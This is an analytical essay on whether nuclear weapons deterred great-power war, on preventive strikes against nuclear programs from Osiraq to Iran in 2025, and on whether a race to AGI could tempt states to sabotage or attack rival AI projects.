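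Great-power wars were already becoming rarer before 1945, so the long peace since then might only continue that decline. How unusual this peace looks depends on the period used for comparison. If such wars began at random at the 1815–1913 rate of about four a century, there would be about a 16% chance of seeing no more than one, the Korean War, in the 81 years since 1945. At the 1815–1945 rate, which includes both world wars, the chance would be about 2%.

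Most statisticians would not conclude from the first comparison that anything changed after 1945, but they might from the second. Even if the rate of great-power war did fall, this would not show that nuclear weapons were the reason.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested whether the long peace after 1945 reflects a change in the underlying chance of war. In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), he used data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 to build statistical models in which that chance never changed. Periods like the one after 1945 were not unusual in these models. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

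Clauset's result is a good reason not to treat a few peaceful decades as proof that the world has changed. But a test that would take more than a century to detect a change can easily miss a real one. He also studied wars between any states, including the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, in which neither side had nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons prevented war only between the few states that had them, his test could miss much of that effect.

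In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller measured how often states used force against each other, adjusting for how many pairs of states could realistically fight. He found no long decline before the end of the Cold War, when the rate fell. He also did not find that wars had become less likely to grow very deadly once they began. These findings weaken one of the main rivals to the nuclear explanation, the idea that people have steadily turned against war. They also suggest that nuclear weapons did not make states in general less willing to use force, though the weapons could still have prevented the largest wars between nuclear powers.

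### The stability–instability paradox

If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer fighting a smaller one. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described this problem in 1965, and strategists now call it the *stability–instability paradox*. In the table above, a 0.1% chance of nuclear war leaves the bargain almost as it would be without nuclear weapons. Leaders may even be bolder than before if they think their rival's fear of nuclear war will keep it from fighting back hard.

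Jervis doubted that the paradox would make conventional war much more likely, because an attacker could not be sure of keeping such a war under control. If nuclear deterrence depends on leaders fearing that a small war might grow, some instability may help prevent small wars.

*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supports the stability-instability paradox with a formal model. In the model, each side's incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons depends on whether the other could retaliate and on what each expects the other to do. When at least one side has such an incentive, conventional war becomes much less likely. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is among real states.

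The danger of nuclear war, rather than its absence, may encourage limited attacks by Pakistan on India. Pakistan has the weaker conventional forces, so if there were little danger of nuclear war, India could respond to an attack with a large invasion. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) argues that Pakistan can launch limited attacks because a full-scale war would risk nuclear escalation.

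Both accounts could be right about different rivals. A strong attacker may be freer to use force when nuclear war is unlikely, while a weak one may rely on the danger of nuclear war to limit the response. Conventional forces therefore still matter between nuclear powers. They affect who is likely to win, how long the fighting lasts, and how many chances there are for a nuclear accident. Schram finds in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that states may need larger conventional forces for deterrence once they account for this risk.

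### Comparing pairs of states

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of states, year by year, according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. Pairs in which both had them were far less likely to fight a war, but more likely to have lower-level conflicts. War was more likely when only one state had them.

The estimate implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than two states without nuclear weapons. Steward reports a 95% confidence interval of 893,000 to 8,531,000 times, but the estimate was much less certain than this interval suggests, because the data contained no wars between two nuclear-armed states. Ordinary statistical methods fail when the event being predicted never happens in one of the groups.

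Bell and Miller (2013) reran the analysis and reported that a computational error had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used a method better suited to very rare events and found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war. Such states were also not significantly more likely to have smaller conflicts, once Bell and Miller accounted for how often the same states had clashed before they got nuclear weapons.

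Low-level conflict was more common when only one side had nuclear weapons. The additional conflict mostly involved new opponents rather than old enemies, which suggests that nuclear states had begun to pursue interests in more places. There was little sign that they used their weapons as a shield to attack stronger states they had previously feared.

Nuclear weapons could still have an effect despite the finding of "not significantly less likely", because there are few observations of pairs of countries that both have them. The similar data set that Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) compiled for *No paradox here* has only 1,115 yearly observations of such pairs, compared with 513,622 of pairs in which neither country has nuclear weapons. If non-nuclear pairs went to war once in every 5,000 observations, we would expect only about 0.2 wars between nuclear pairs at the same rate, so seeing none would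 tell us almost nothing. Steward thinks the evidence is too thin to rule out even an average of one nuclear war between rivals per century. Bell and Miller themselves say that nuclear weapons might still deter wars of conquest.

Most of the pairs of states in these studies are also poor comparisons because they have little reason to fight, with or without nuclear weapons. Tanzania and Turkey have never had much reason to fight, and neither have nuclear-armed France and Britain in recent times. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, nuclear pairs had an average conflict score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons. States with dangerous enemies have more reason to build nuclear weapons, so this difference does not show that the weapons caused conflict.

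Bailo and Goldsmith studied three rivalries before and after both sides had nuclear weapons. For each, they combined data on other pairs of states into an artificial rivalry that closely matched the real one in the earlier years, then used it to estimate what would have happened without nuclear weapons on both sides. India and Pakistan had more conflict than estimated after 1990, the year Bailo and Goldsmith consider Pakistan to have acquired the bomb. Conflict did not exceed the estimate for China and India after 1988 or for the United States and North Korea after 2006.

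The result fits the idea that nuclear weapons mainly embolden a weaker state that cares more about the dispute than its rival does, as Pakistan may about Kashmir. North Korea should fit that description too, but the data end in 2010, only four years after its first nuclear test. Three cases are too few to support much of a conclusion about nuclear rivals in general.

Studying only crises excludes the many pairs of states that have nothing to fight about. *Nuclear weapons as shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000. It found that opponents of nuclear-armed states used violence with more restraint, but that nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Steward similarly found that states' military disputes became wars only a third as often after they acquired nuclear weapons as before. Comparisons over time can't rule out the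 effects of other changes after 1945, but both results suggest that nuclear weapons make crises less likely to become wars rather than preventing crises.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and said he would answer any missile launched from Cuba with a full attack on the Soviet Union. Some of his advisers wanted to invade the island. They did not know that Soviet troops there probably already had short-range nuclear weapons they could use against an invasion.

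Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Steward thinks that an invasion or a Soviet attempt to break the blockade could have led to a world war. Mueller thinks the danger was much smaller. He cites evidence that Khrushchev wanted a way out of the crisis from early on and that Kennedy would have accepted embarrassing terms. David Welch and James Blight, who studied records of the American discussions, put the odds that the United States would have gone to war at "next to zero".

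That estimate concerns a deliberate decision by American leaders, but war could also have started in other ways. On 27 October, the US Navy dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, apparently without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

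Fear of nuclear war plausibly made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to compromise during the Cuban missile crisis. But their dispute was about nuclear weapons, so the crisis is not straightforward evidence that the weapons made war less likely. The submarine incident shows that nuclear weapons created a new way for a war to start without either leader choosing it.

False alarms pose a similar danger. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly that the warning was false. Nuclear weapons make deliberate war irrational, but a leader who has only minutes to decide whether to launch before an attack arrives could start a war by mistake.

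### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Dozens of soldiers died on each side in the fighting that month, and the two sides clashed again in August. Both countries had nuclear weapons, though China's force was small and might not have survived a Soviet attack. Soviet officials hinted that they might strike China's nuclear facilities. In September, the Soviet and Chinese premiers, Alexei Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport, and the two governments began to calm the dispute.

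Nuclear weapons did not prevent the border fighting between China and the Soviet Union in 1969. They may have helped to keep it from growing, especially since Chinese leaders took the Soviet threats seriously. But Mueller points out that Soviet leaders also feared a long conventional war against a country with such a large population. This was the closest two nuclear-armed great powers have come to open war, and it is unclear whether the danger of nuclear war or of a long conventional one held them back.

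### India and Pakistan

In a US Army monograph, Morris counted the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict and the Kargil War of 1999 as the only direct conflicts between nuclear powers up to that time. More than 1,000 people died at Kargil. India fought to drive the Pakistani forces out but did not cross the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, even though attacking supply lines on the Pakistani side would have helped.

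Scholars disagree about why India showed restraint at Kargil. The Indian army's chief of staff said that political leaders wanted international support, and Kapur takes this as evidence that concern for world opinion restrained India. Sumit Ganguly finds this hard to believe because the Indian public was angry and an election was approaching. He thinks Indian leaders feared nuclear escalation, though he infers this from their situation rather than from their public statements. Gerchicoff, in *Restraining Kargil*, also considers nuclear deterrence the best explanation.

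It is equally unclear whether nuclear weapons encouraged Pakistan to attack. Ankit Panda and Vipin Narang argue that the weapons made Pakistan bolder for a time, even though it gained nothing in the end. War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* disputes this. Nuclear weapons may have helped cause the war, kept it small, or done both.

In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. On 7 May, India launched strikes on what it said were militant sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. The two countries then attacked each other with aircraft, drones and missiles, and India hit several Pakistani air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire on 10 May.

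Sood (2026) argues in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that nuclear weapons make an all-out war over territory unlikely but leave room for terrorist attacks, retaliation and escalation. India and Pakistan fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971, and have not fought on that scale since their nuclear tests in 1998. But they also avoided a major war between 1971 and the late 1980s, before Pakistan had a usable nuclear weapon.

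India's responses have also grown. It kept its forces on its own side of the line in 1999, sent troops across it in 2016, bombed a target in Pakistan itself in 2019 and struck air bases in 2025. Its leaders may have learned that they can use more force than they once thought without provoking a nuclear response. Each success could make the next attack seem safer, but neither side knows exactly where the limit is. India and Pakistan are not great powers by the definition used here. Their conflicts show how deterrence can work between nuclear rivals, but not how often it would work between the United States and China.

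### Weapons and the decision to fight

Nuclear weapons probably made great-power war less likely, given the evidence from crises and the logic of second-strike capability, although nobody has measured the effect well. They gave both superpowers a strong reason to keep the Cold War from becoming a direct war, even though they did not settle it. If nuclear weapons did have this effect, then weapons can change whether states fight as well as how.

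Mueller thinks the superpowers were already afraid of another world war fought with tanks, bombers and mass-produced munitions. If so, older technology had made war destructive enough to deter them without nuclear weapons. He disagrees with Jervis mainly about how much destruction it takes to frighten leaders. Both think that what leaders expect a war to be like affects whether they start one, so Mueller's argument doesn't support the claim that weapons affect only how war is fought.

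A weapon that makes war less likely can still increase the average number of deaths from war. If nuclear weapons cut the yearly risk of a great-power war from 5% to 1% but made such a war 20 times as deadly, average deaths per year from these wars would quadruple.

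## Can a weapon cause a war before it exists?

A country that is about to get nuclear weapons can become a target, even if having them may protect it later, because its rivals may decide to fight while they still have the advantage. A weapon that nobody has built yet can't help either army, so any effect it has is on whether the war starts.

The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon quotes him to support the more modest claim that preventive motives have been more common and more important than fear of an imminent attack.

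Fearon uses the 1991 American war against Iraq to illustrate the fear of a bad peace rather than a later attack. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States. But it would have controlled so much oil that Americans would have had to live with its demands.

### When is fighting now better than waiting?

Suppose that a declining state and a rising state dispute a territory that provides benefits worth 1 a year. Whoever wins a war keeps all of it from then on. Four numbers determine whether the declining state attacks:

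- *p* is its chance of winning a war today.
- *q* is its chance of winning once its rival has grown stronger.
- *c* is the cost of war to each side, spread over the years.
- *d* is how much each government values next year's benefits compared with this year's.

Fighting today is worth *p* − *c* a year to the declining state. To prevent an attack, the rising state can offer the whole territory this year. But once it is stronger, it could get 1 − *q* − *c* by fighting, so nobody would believe a promise to accept less than that. The declining state can therefore expect at most the remainder, *q* + *c*, in every later year. This year counts for 1 − *d* of the total and all the later years together count for *d*, so the declining state fights if

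*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d*(*q* + *c*).

The condition is a simple version of one that the political scientist Robert Powell derived. The table shows what it implies when *d* is 0.9.

| Declining state's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most that waiting could be worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in one year | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | War |
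| Falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in one year | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | Peace |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in four equal yearly steps | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | Peace |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in one year | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.73 | Peace |

In the first row, the declining state could have everything this year and 0.3 a year after that, which is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The rising state cannot make a believable offer that is generous enough to prevent war. In the second row, each later year is worth 0.5 instead of 0.3, which is enough to keep the peace.

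The third row ends with the same balance of power as the first. But the change takes four years, so the rising state can give up the whole territory for four years instead of one. Those years count for about 0.34 of the total, and the later years add about 0.20. The rising state would accept this because it does better by waiting for its strong years than by fighting at today's odds.

The shift in power in the last row is as large and sudden as in the first, but the cost of war is so high that neither state wants to fight. With that shift, war is worthwhile for the declining state only if it costs each side less than about 0.17.

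If both governments care almost as much about the future as about the present, the condition reduces to *p* − *q* > 2*c*, which means the fall in the declining state's chance of winning must exceed the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would together lose by fighting. Economic growth rarely shifts power that fast, but a new weapon might.

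Powell's condition identifies the cases in which no believable offer could prevent war. War can also happen in milder cases if the rising state offers its rival too little. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes all the demands, and once it is stronger it leaves its rival only *q* − *c*, the rival's payoff from fighting. The fall to 0.4 then makes waiting worth 0.37 to the declining state, so it attacks. It also attacks in the gradual case, because the first step alone reduces the value of waiting to 0.46. The peaceful results in the second and third rows therefore depend on the rising state sharing what both sides save by avoiding war.

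### Giving up some of the new strength

A rising state can't make a believable promise not to use its future strength, but it may be able to give some of that strength away. Fearon points out that this can be worth doing because it may prevent an attack. European governments used to do something similar with territory. A state that gained land was expected to let its rivals gain some too, a practice diplomats called compensation.

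An agreement to limit a weapons program can reduce the incentive to attack before the weapon is built. In 1994 the United States seriously considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities, and William Perry, the defense secretary, later said that the government had been prepared to risk a war. Instead, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal reduced the expected shift in power, so the Americans didn't have to trust North Korea to behave well with a bomb. It collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon four years later.

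Such deals are harder to make if the last step in building a weapon changes the balance of power all at once. Powell and Fearon studied this problem for territory. If each small piece of land changes the chance of victory only slightly, the stronger state can demand a little at a time, and the weaker one always prefers giving in to fighting. But giving up a mountain pass might suddenly expose the rest of the country. Powell found that if war destroys a tenth of the benefits in dispute, a single concession has to shift the chance of victory by at least 11 percentage points to make war certain, even when both sides care a lot about the future. A first nuclear weapon might cause a shift that large, though few hills or rivers would.

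### Programs that may be secret

The argument so far has assumed that both states know what is coming. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) argues that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which governments choose to make and can try to hide.

Their model predicts peace if everyone can see the investment. The threat of preventive war deters the weaker state from starting a program, so neither the program nor the war happens. But if the investment is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret and reveal it only once it is finished. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive proof that a program exists.

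The earlier numbers can show how strong the evidence of a rival's secret program would have to be before a state should attack. Suppose the program would cut the state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance would stay at 0.6 without it. Waiting is worth at most 0.37 if the program exists and 0.73 if it doesn't, and attacking is worth 0.50 either way. The state should attack only if it thinks a program is at least 64% likely. If each side lost 0.05 by fighting instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall to 38%. A government that attacked when it was only 38% sure would often attack a country that had no program.

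Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The United States was far stronger than Iraq and expected to win easily. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Saddam Hussein could have tried harder to prove this, but he told his interrogators that he had wanted Iran to think he might have dangerous weapons. A state with several enemies may not be able to reassure one of them without looking weak to another.

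The political scientist David Lake called this theory an important addition to work on the causes of war, but challenged parts of it in the Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics. He noted that it depends on a delay between starting an investment and getting any military benefit from it. Without that delay, a rival would have no time to attack.

If Debs and Monteiro are right, counting preventive wars will understate how much future weapons affect governments, because a convincing threat of attack deters some governments from starting a program and no war follows. The theory also implies that spying and inspections can make war less likely. They help a country without a program show that it has none, and they make a country that wants one less confident that it could finish in secret.

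### Do states attack rivals that are getting stronger?

The theory is hard to test because preventive war depends on what leaders expect, while most data measure only how strong states already were. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) used a statistical model to predict each state's future power and, from that, its future chance of winning a war against another state. They found that the other state was more likely to start a war when this chance was predicted to rise.

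This is better evidence than a few well-chosen examples, but it doesn't show that fear of the future caused the attacks. Rising states may also make new demands or provoke their neighbors. And the model's predictions may differ from what leaders believed at the time. In July 1949, for example, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the test took place that August.

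*Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of commitment problems predict too many wars because they assume that leaders can foresee shifts in power. In its own model, states have to estimate future power from past and present power, and they fight less often.

Debs and Monteiro seem to say the opposite, since uncertainty leads to war in their theory. The two results are compatible if uncertainty affects governments differently. A government that judges mainly by past trends will miss a sudden change and have no reason to attack, while one that already suspects a secret program may attack because it can't rule the program out.

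Research summarized by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the more likely others were to attack it, especially over territory. Once it had them, the risk fell sharply, though not below the risk for states that had never tried to build them.

That pattern is hard to explain by hostility alone. States with dangerous enemies are more likely to want nuclear weapons, which could explain why their overall risk of attack is higher. But to explain the pattern, hostility would also have to grow as the program advanced and fade once it succeeded. A simpler explanation for both changes is that enemies have limited time to attack before the weapon is ready. The result on territory suggests that a program is most dangerous when the two states already have something to fight about.

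### Attacks on nuclear programs

Attacks on nuclear facilities provide the most direct evidence on whether a weapon can cause a war before it exists. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* (Fuhrmann) counts more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and the early 2010s when states without nuclear weapons had their nuclear facilities or materials targeted.

Most attacks on nuclear programs happened during wars that had started for other reasons. British commandos tried to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and Allied bombers hit it the following year. Iran and Iraq attacked each other's reactors in the 1980s, and American aircraft bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. These cases provide little evidence about whether nuclear programs cause wars. Before 2025, the clearest surprise attacks in peacetime were Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

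*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) uses statistical models to study when states attacked or seriously considered attacking nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. Both were more likely if the two countries had fought before, if the country with the program was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. Fuhrmann also notes that every such attack on a state without nuclear weapons targeted a non-democracy, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all built or considered building the bomb.

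In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported that their results challenged the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. But Fuhrmann thinks the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the likely military harm to itself. Both could be true, because the data set combines attacks with serious plans for attacks. It is therefore better at showing when governments start considering force than why they decide against it, and the likely harm may matter most in that later decision.

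The table compares the most important cases, including several in which a government decided not to attack.

| Possible attacker | Target | Years | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | 1945–54 | From 1949 | No attack |
| United States | China | 1960–64 | Not until the end | No attack |
| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Yes, a small number | No attack |
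| Israel | Iraq | 1981 | No | Bombed a reactor |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | No | No attack |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | None confirmed | Made a deal |
| Israel | Syria | 2007 | No | Bombed a reactor |
| Israel and United States | Iran | 2025 | No | Bombed many sites |

### Why did the great powers hold back?

Before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, some Americans wanted to use their country's nuclear monopoly while it lasted. But in 1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs. They could have destroyed Soviet cities but probably could not have stopped the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe. The monopoly was therefore a smaller advantage than it might seem, and using it would have led to heavy losses.

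The debate continued after the Soviet test. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting a war to secure peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech. NSC 68, a major review of American strategy written that year, rejected a surprise attack on the grounds that it was unlikely to make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant.

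President Eisenhower also considered preventive war in 1953. In a letter that Powell quotes, he worried that the cost of staying ready for war indefinitely would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Eisenhower apparently thought that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he wasn't sure it could afford to do so forever. This motive differs from fear of a shift in power because it would exist even if the balance of power never changed. His administration formally rejected preventive war in late 1954.

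In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear program. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using small nuclear weapons against the facilities and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them. In 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about stopping the program, but Khrushchev was not interested.

State Department planners concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb the next month. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it did not face a sharp loss of power.

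During the 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. The Americans showed that they would not welcome one, which gave Soviet leaders another reason for caution besides the risk of Chinese retaliation and a long war.

In all three cases, a great power worried about a rival's nuclear weapons and decided not to start a war over them. The reasons mostly fit Powell's condition. War with the Soviet Union or China would have been very destructive, which made fighting less attractive whatever happened later. The Americans also did not expect a Chinese bomb to weaken them much.

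Great-power status alone does not explain the restraint. Like the Soviet Union and China, North Korea and Pakistan could do serious damage in return if attacked. North Korea was poor and had few friends in 1994, but its artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. India's leaders made several plans in the 1980s to destroy Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Indira Gandhi approved an attack before calling it off at the last minute. Indian officials worried about foreign condemnation. They also had to protect their own facilities, which Pakistan considered attacking in 1984.

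Three decisions are too few to show that great powers will always hold back. Fear of Russian growth helped lead Germany into war in 1914. The leaders of the 1950s and 1960s also had a reasonably effective alternative to attacking, which was to deter a rival after it got the bomb. If they had expected the new weapon to leave them defenseless, the same drawbacks might not have stopped them.

### Iraq and Syria

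Israel's attack on Iraq in 1981 was much easier. The Osiraq reactor near Baghdad was the center of Iraq's nuclear program, so Israel had to destroy only one site. Iraq was also at war with Iran and in a poor position to retaliate. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

France had supplied Iraq's reactor for peaceful purposes, and international inspectors had access to it. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, nevertheless said that Iraq would have used it to build bombs and cause another Holocaust. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973. Israel did not attack Algeria, which may also have wanted nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because Israel and Algeria had no history of major war.

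In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then destroyed the reactor itself, and few governments criticized it. The comparison is unusually clear because both countries could have destroyed the reactor and differed mainly in how much they had to fear from a Syrian bomb.

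Neither attack led to a wider war. They show that a future weapon can cause a state to use force, but they are weaker evidence that it can cause a large war, because the raids were attractive partly because the attackers had little to lose.

The raids also differ from the wars in Powell's model, where the winner gets a lasting share of the benefits. Bombing a reactor leaves the other government in power and its scientists' knowledge mostly intact. After 1981, Iraq continued with a large secret program to enrich uranium. A raid may therefore only delay the weapon, and it can lead the government to hide its next program, which Debs and Monteiro would expect to make that program more dangerous.

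### Was the war with Iran about technology or enmity?

On 13 June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, air defenses, missile forces and military leaders. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities. On 22 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

The timing fits a preventive motive. Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to 60%, technically close to weapons grade. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could build a bomb within a short time. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building one. Both statements could be correct, since a country can get closer to being able to build a weapon without deciding to build it. Israel's leaders were unwilling to rely on Iran's intentions staying the same.

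But many countries could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly, and no one plans to bomb them. Japan has advanced nuclear technology and a large stock of plutonium, yet neither Israel nor the United States regards it as a threat. Iran's nuclear program alarmed them because Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades and armed groups that fought it.

Enmity explains the timing less well, because Iran and Israel had been enemies since the Iranian revolution of 1979. Israel had used sabotage and assassination against the nuclear program for years without launching an open war. But the two countries attacked each other directly in April and October 2024, so their conflict was already getting worse for reasons beyond the nuclear program.

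Attacking Iran had also become less dangerous for Israel. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had armed partly to deter such an attack, and damaged Iran's air defenses. Syria's government, an Iranian ally, fell that December. In Powell's terms, Iran's progress reduced what Israel could expect from waiting, while these events raised the value of attacking. Either could have moved Israel toward attacking, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

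Levy argues that in a preventive war the specific disputes are secondary and "the primary issue is power". That describes the American bombing of Fordow fairly well, because it is difficult to see why the United States would have attacked an enrichment plant without a nuclear program to stop. It describes Israel's decision less well, because a rival's future power is frightening mainly when there is already reason to expect the rival to misuse it, and Israel had long expected that of Iran.

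Most plausibly, enmity made Iran a target and the nuclear program helped turn a long conflict into open war. If so, the program made war more likely even though it did not start the quarrel. The case does not show that a great power would take the same risk against another great power, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and could do far less damage than the Soviet Union or China could have.

The bombing did not settle the dispute either, and another war with Iran followed in 2026. An attack that only delays a weapon can leave both sides facing the same problem again, with less trust and more reason for the weaker side to hide what it is building.

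## Would the approach of AGI give states a stronger motive to attack?

Great powers have so far decided against attacking each other's nuclear programs. Some writers on AI think a rival's AGI program would be a more tempting target, because the first state to get AGI might gain a bigger advantage than the atomic bomb gave the United States, and keep it for longer.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs that could survive an attack, it no longer mattered much who had been first. The first state to build AGI, however, might keep its advantage. It could run many copies of the AGI at once and use them to design weapons, break into enemy networks, speed up its economy and build better AI. If the better AI then made further improvements, the state's lead could grow. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack early.

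### The case for a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the assumptions behind this argument. They focus on artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because it offers the clearest route to a decisive military advantage. They are less sure that AGI would provide one, because a country might gain from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, which takes time, and other states might be able to keep up.

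In their view, even superintelligence would be decisive only if it increased military power extremely fast and also undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents. If the increase were slower, rivals could build their own systems or interfere in time. Fearon thinks AGI could not undermine the deterrent of a well-prepared nuclear power.

Katzke and Futerman take these conditions from people who want the United States to race ahead, without claiming that the conditions will hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". If Chinese and Russian leaders believe these predictions, they will see an American project as a threat to their survival and may risk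 war to stop it.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could avoid that risk only if its rivals did not understand how important the technology was, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. They think a project of the necessary size would be almost impossible to hide. China may well think it can win, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States is only months ahead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

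An attack on a nuclear power could itself lead to ruin. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centers and chip factories. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so it might not retaliate with full force. This is plausible, but the attacker would be relying on its enemy's caution just after destroying something that enemy valued very highly.

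In the RAND collection, Brundage makes a similar argument without assuming a particular definition of AGI. If a state thinks a rival is close to building AI that could neutralize its nuclear deterrent, the "imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming, even if the state has incomplete information. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other, whereas the strategic situation with AI could change within weeks or months. Brundage, like Katzke and Futerman, calls such an attack preemptive, but by the definitions used here it would be preventive.

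Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces react to each other faster than people can intervene. Such a war could start without any state having a motive to attack, if armed forces already relied heavily on AI.

### Threatening sabotage to prevent a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang try to turn this danger into a source of stability. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that it is modeled on mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project.

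A rival would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting the data or software used to train an AI system. It could then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. If every state expects this response, none should start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

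MAIM requires more of governments than nuclear deterrence does. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation only has to recognize an attack on itself. Under MAIM, a state has to decide when a rival's research has become a bid for dominance, and then attack first. Much of that research may look like ordinary commercial work. If two governments draw the line in different places, one may think it is enforcing the rules with an attack that the other considers unprovoked.

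*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out another weakness. AI might make surveillance and computer security so good that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working. States could then deter each other only by threatening missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects such threats and proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience.

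Sabotage might still be a substitute for war. Israel sabotaged Iran's nuclear program for years without an open war, and both governments could limit their response partly because neither had to admit what had happened. But the two countries fought openly in 2025, so sabotage may only postpone a decision to use force.

### When would an attack make sense?

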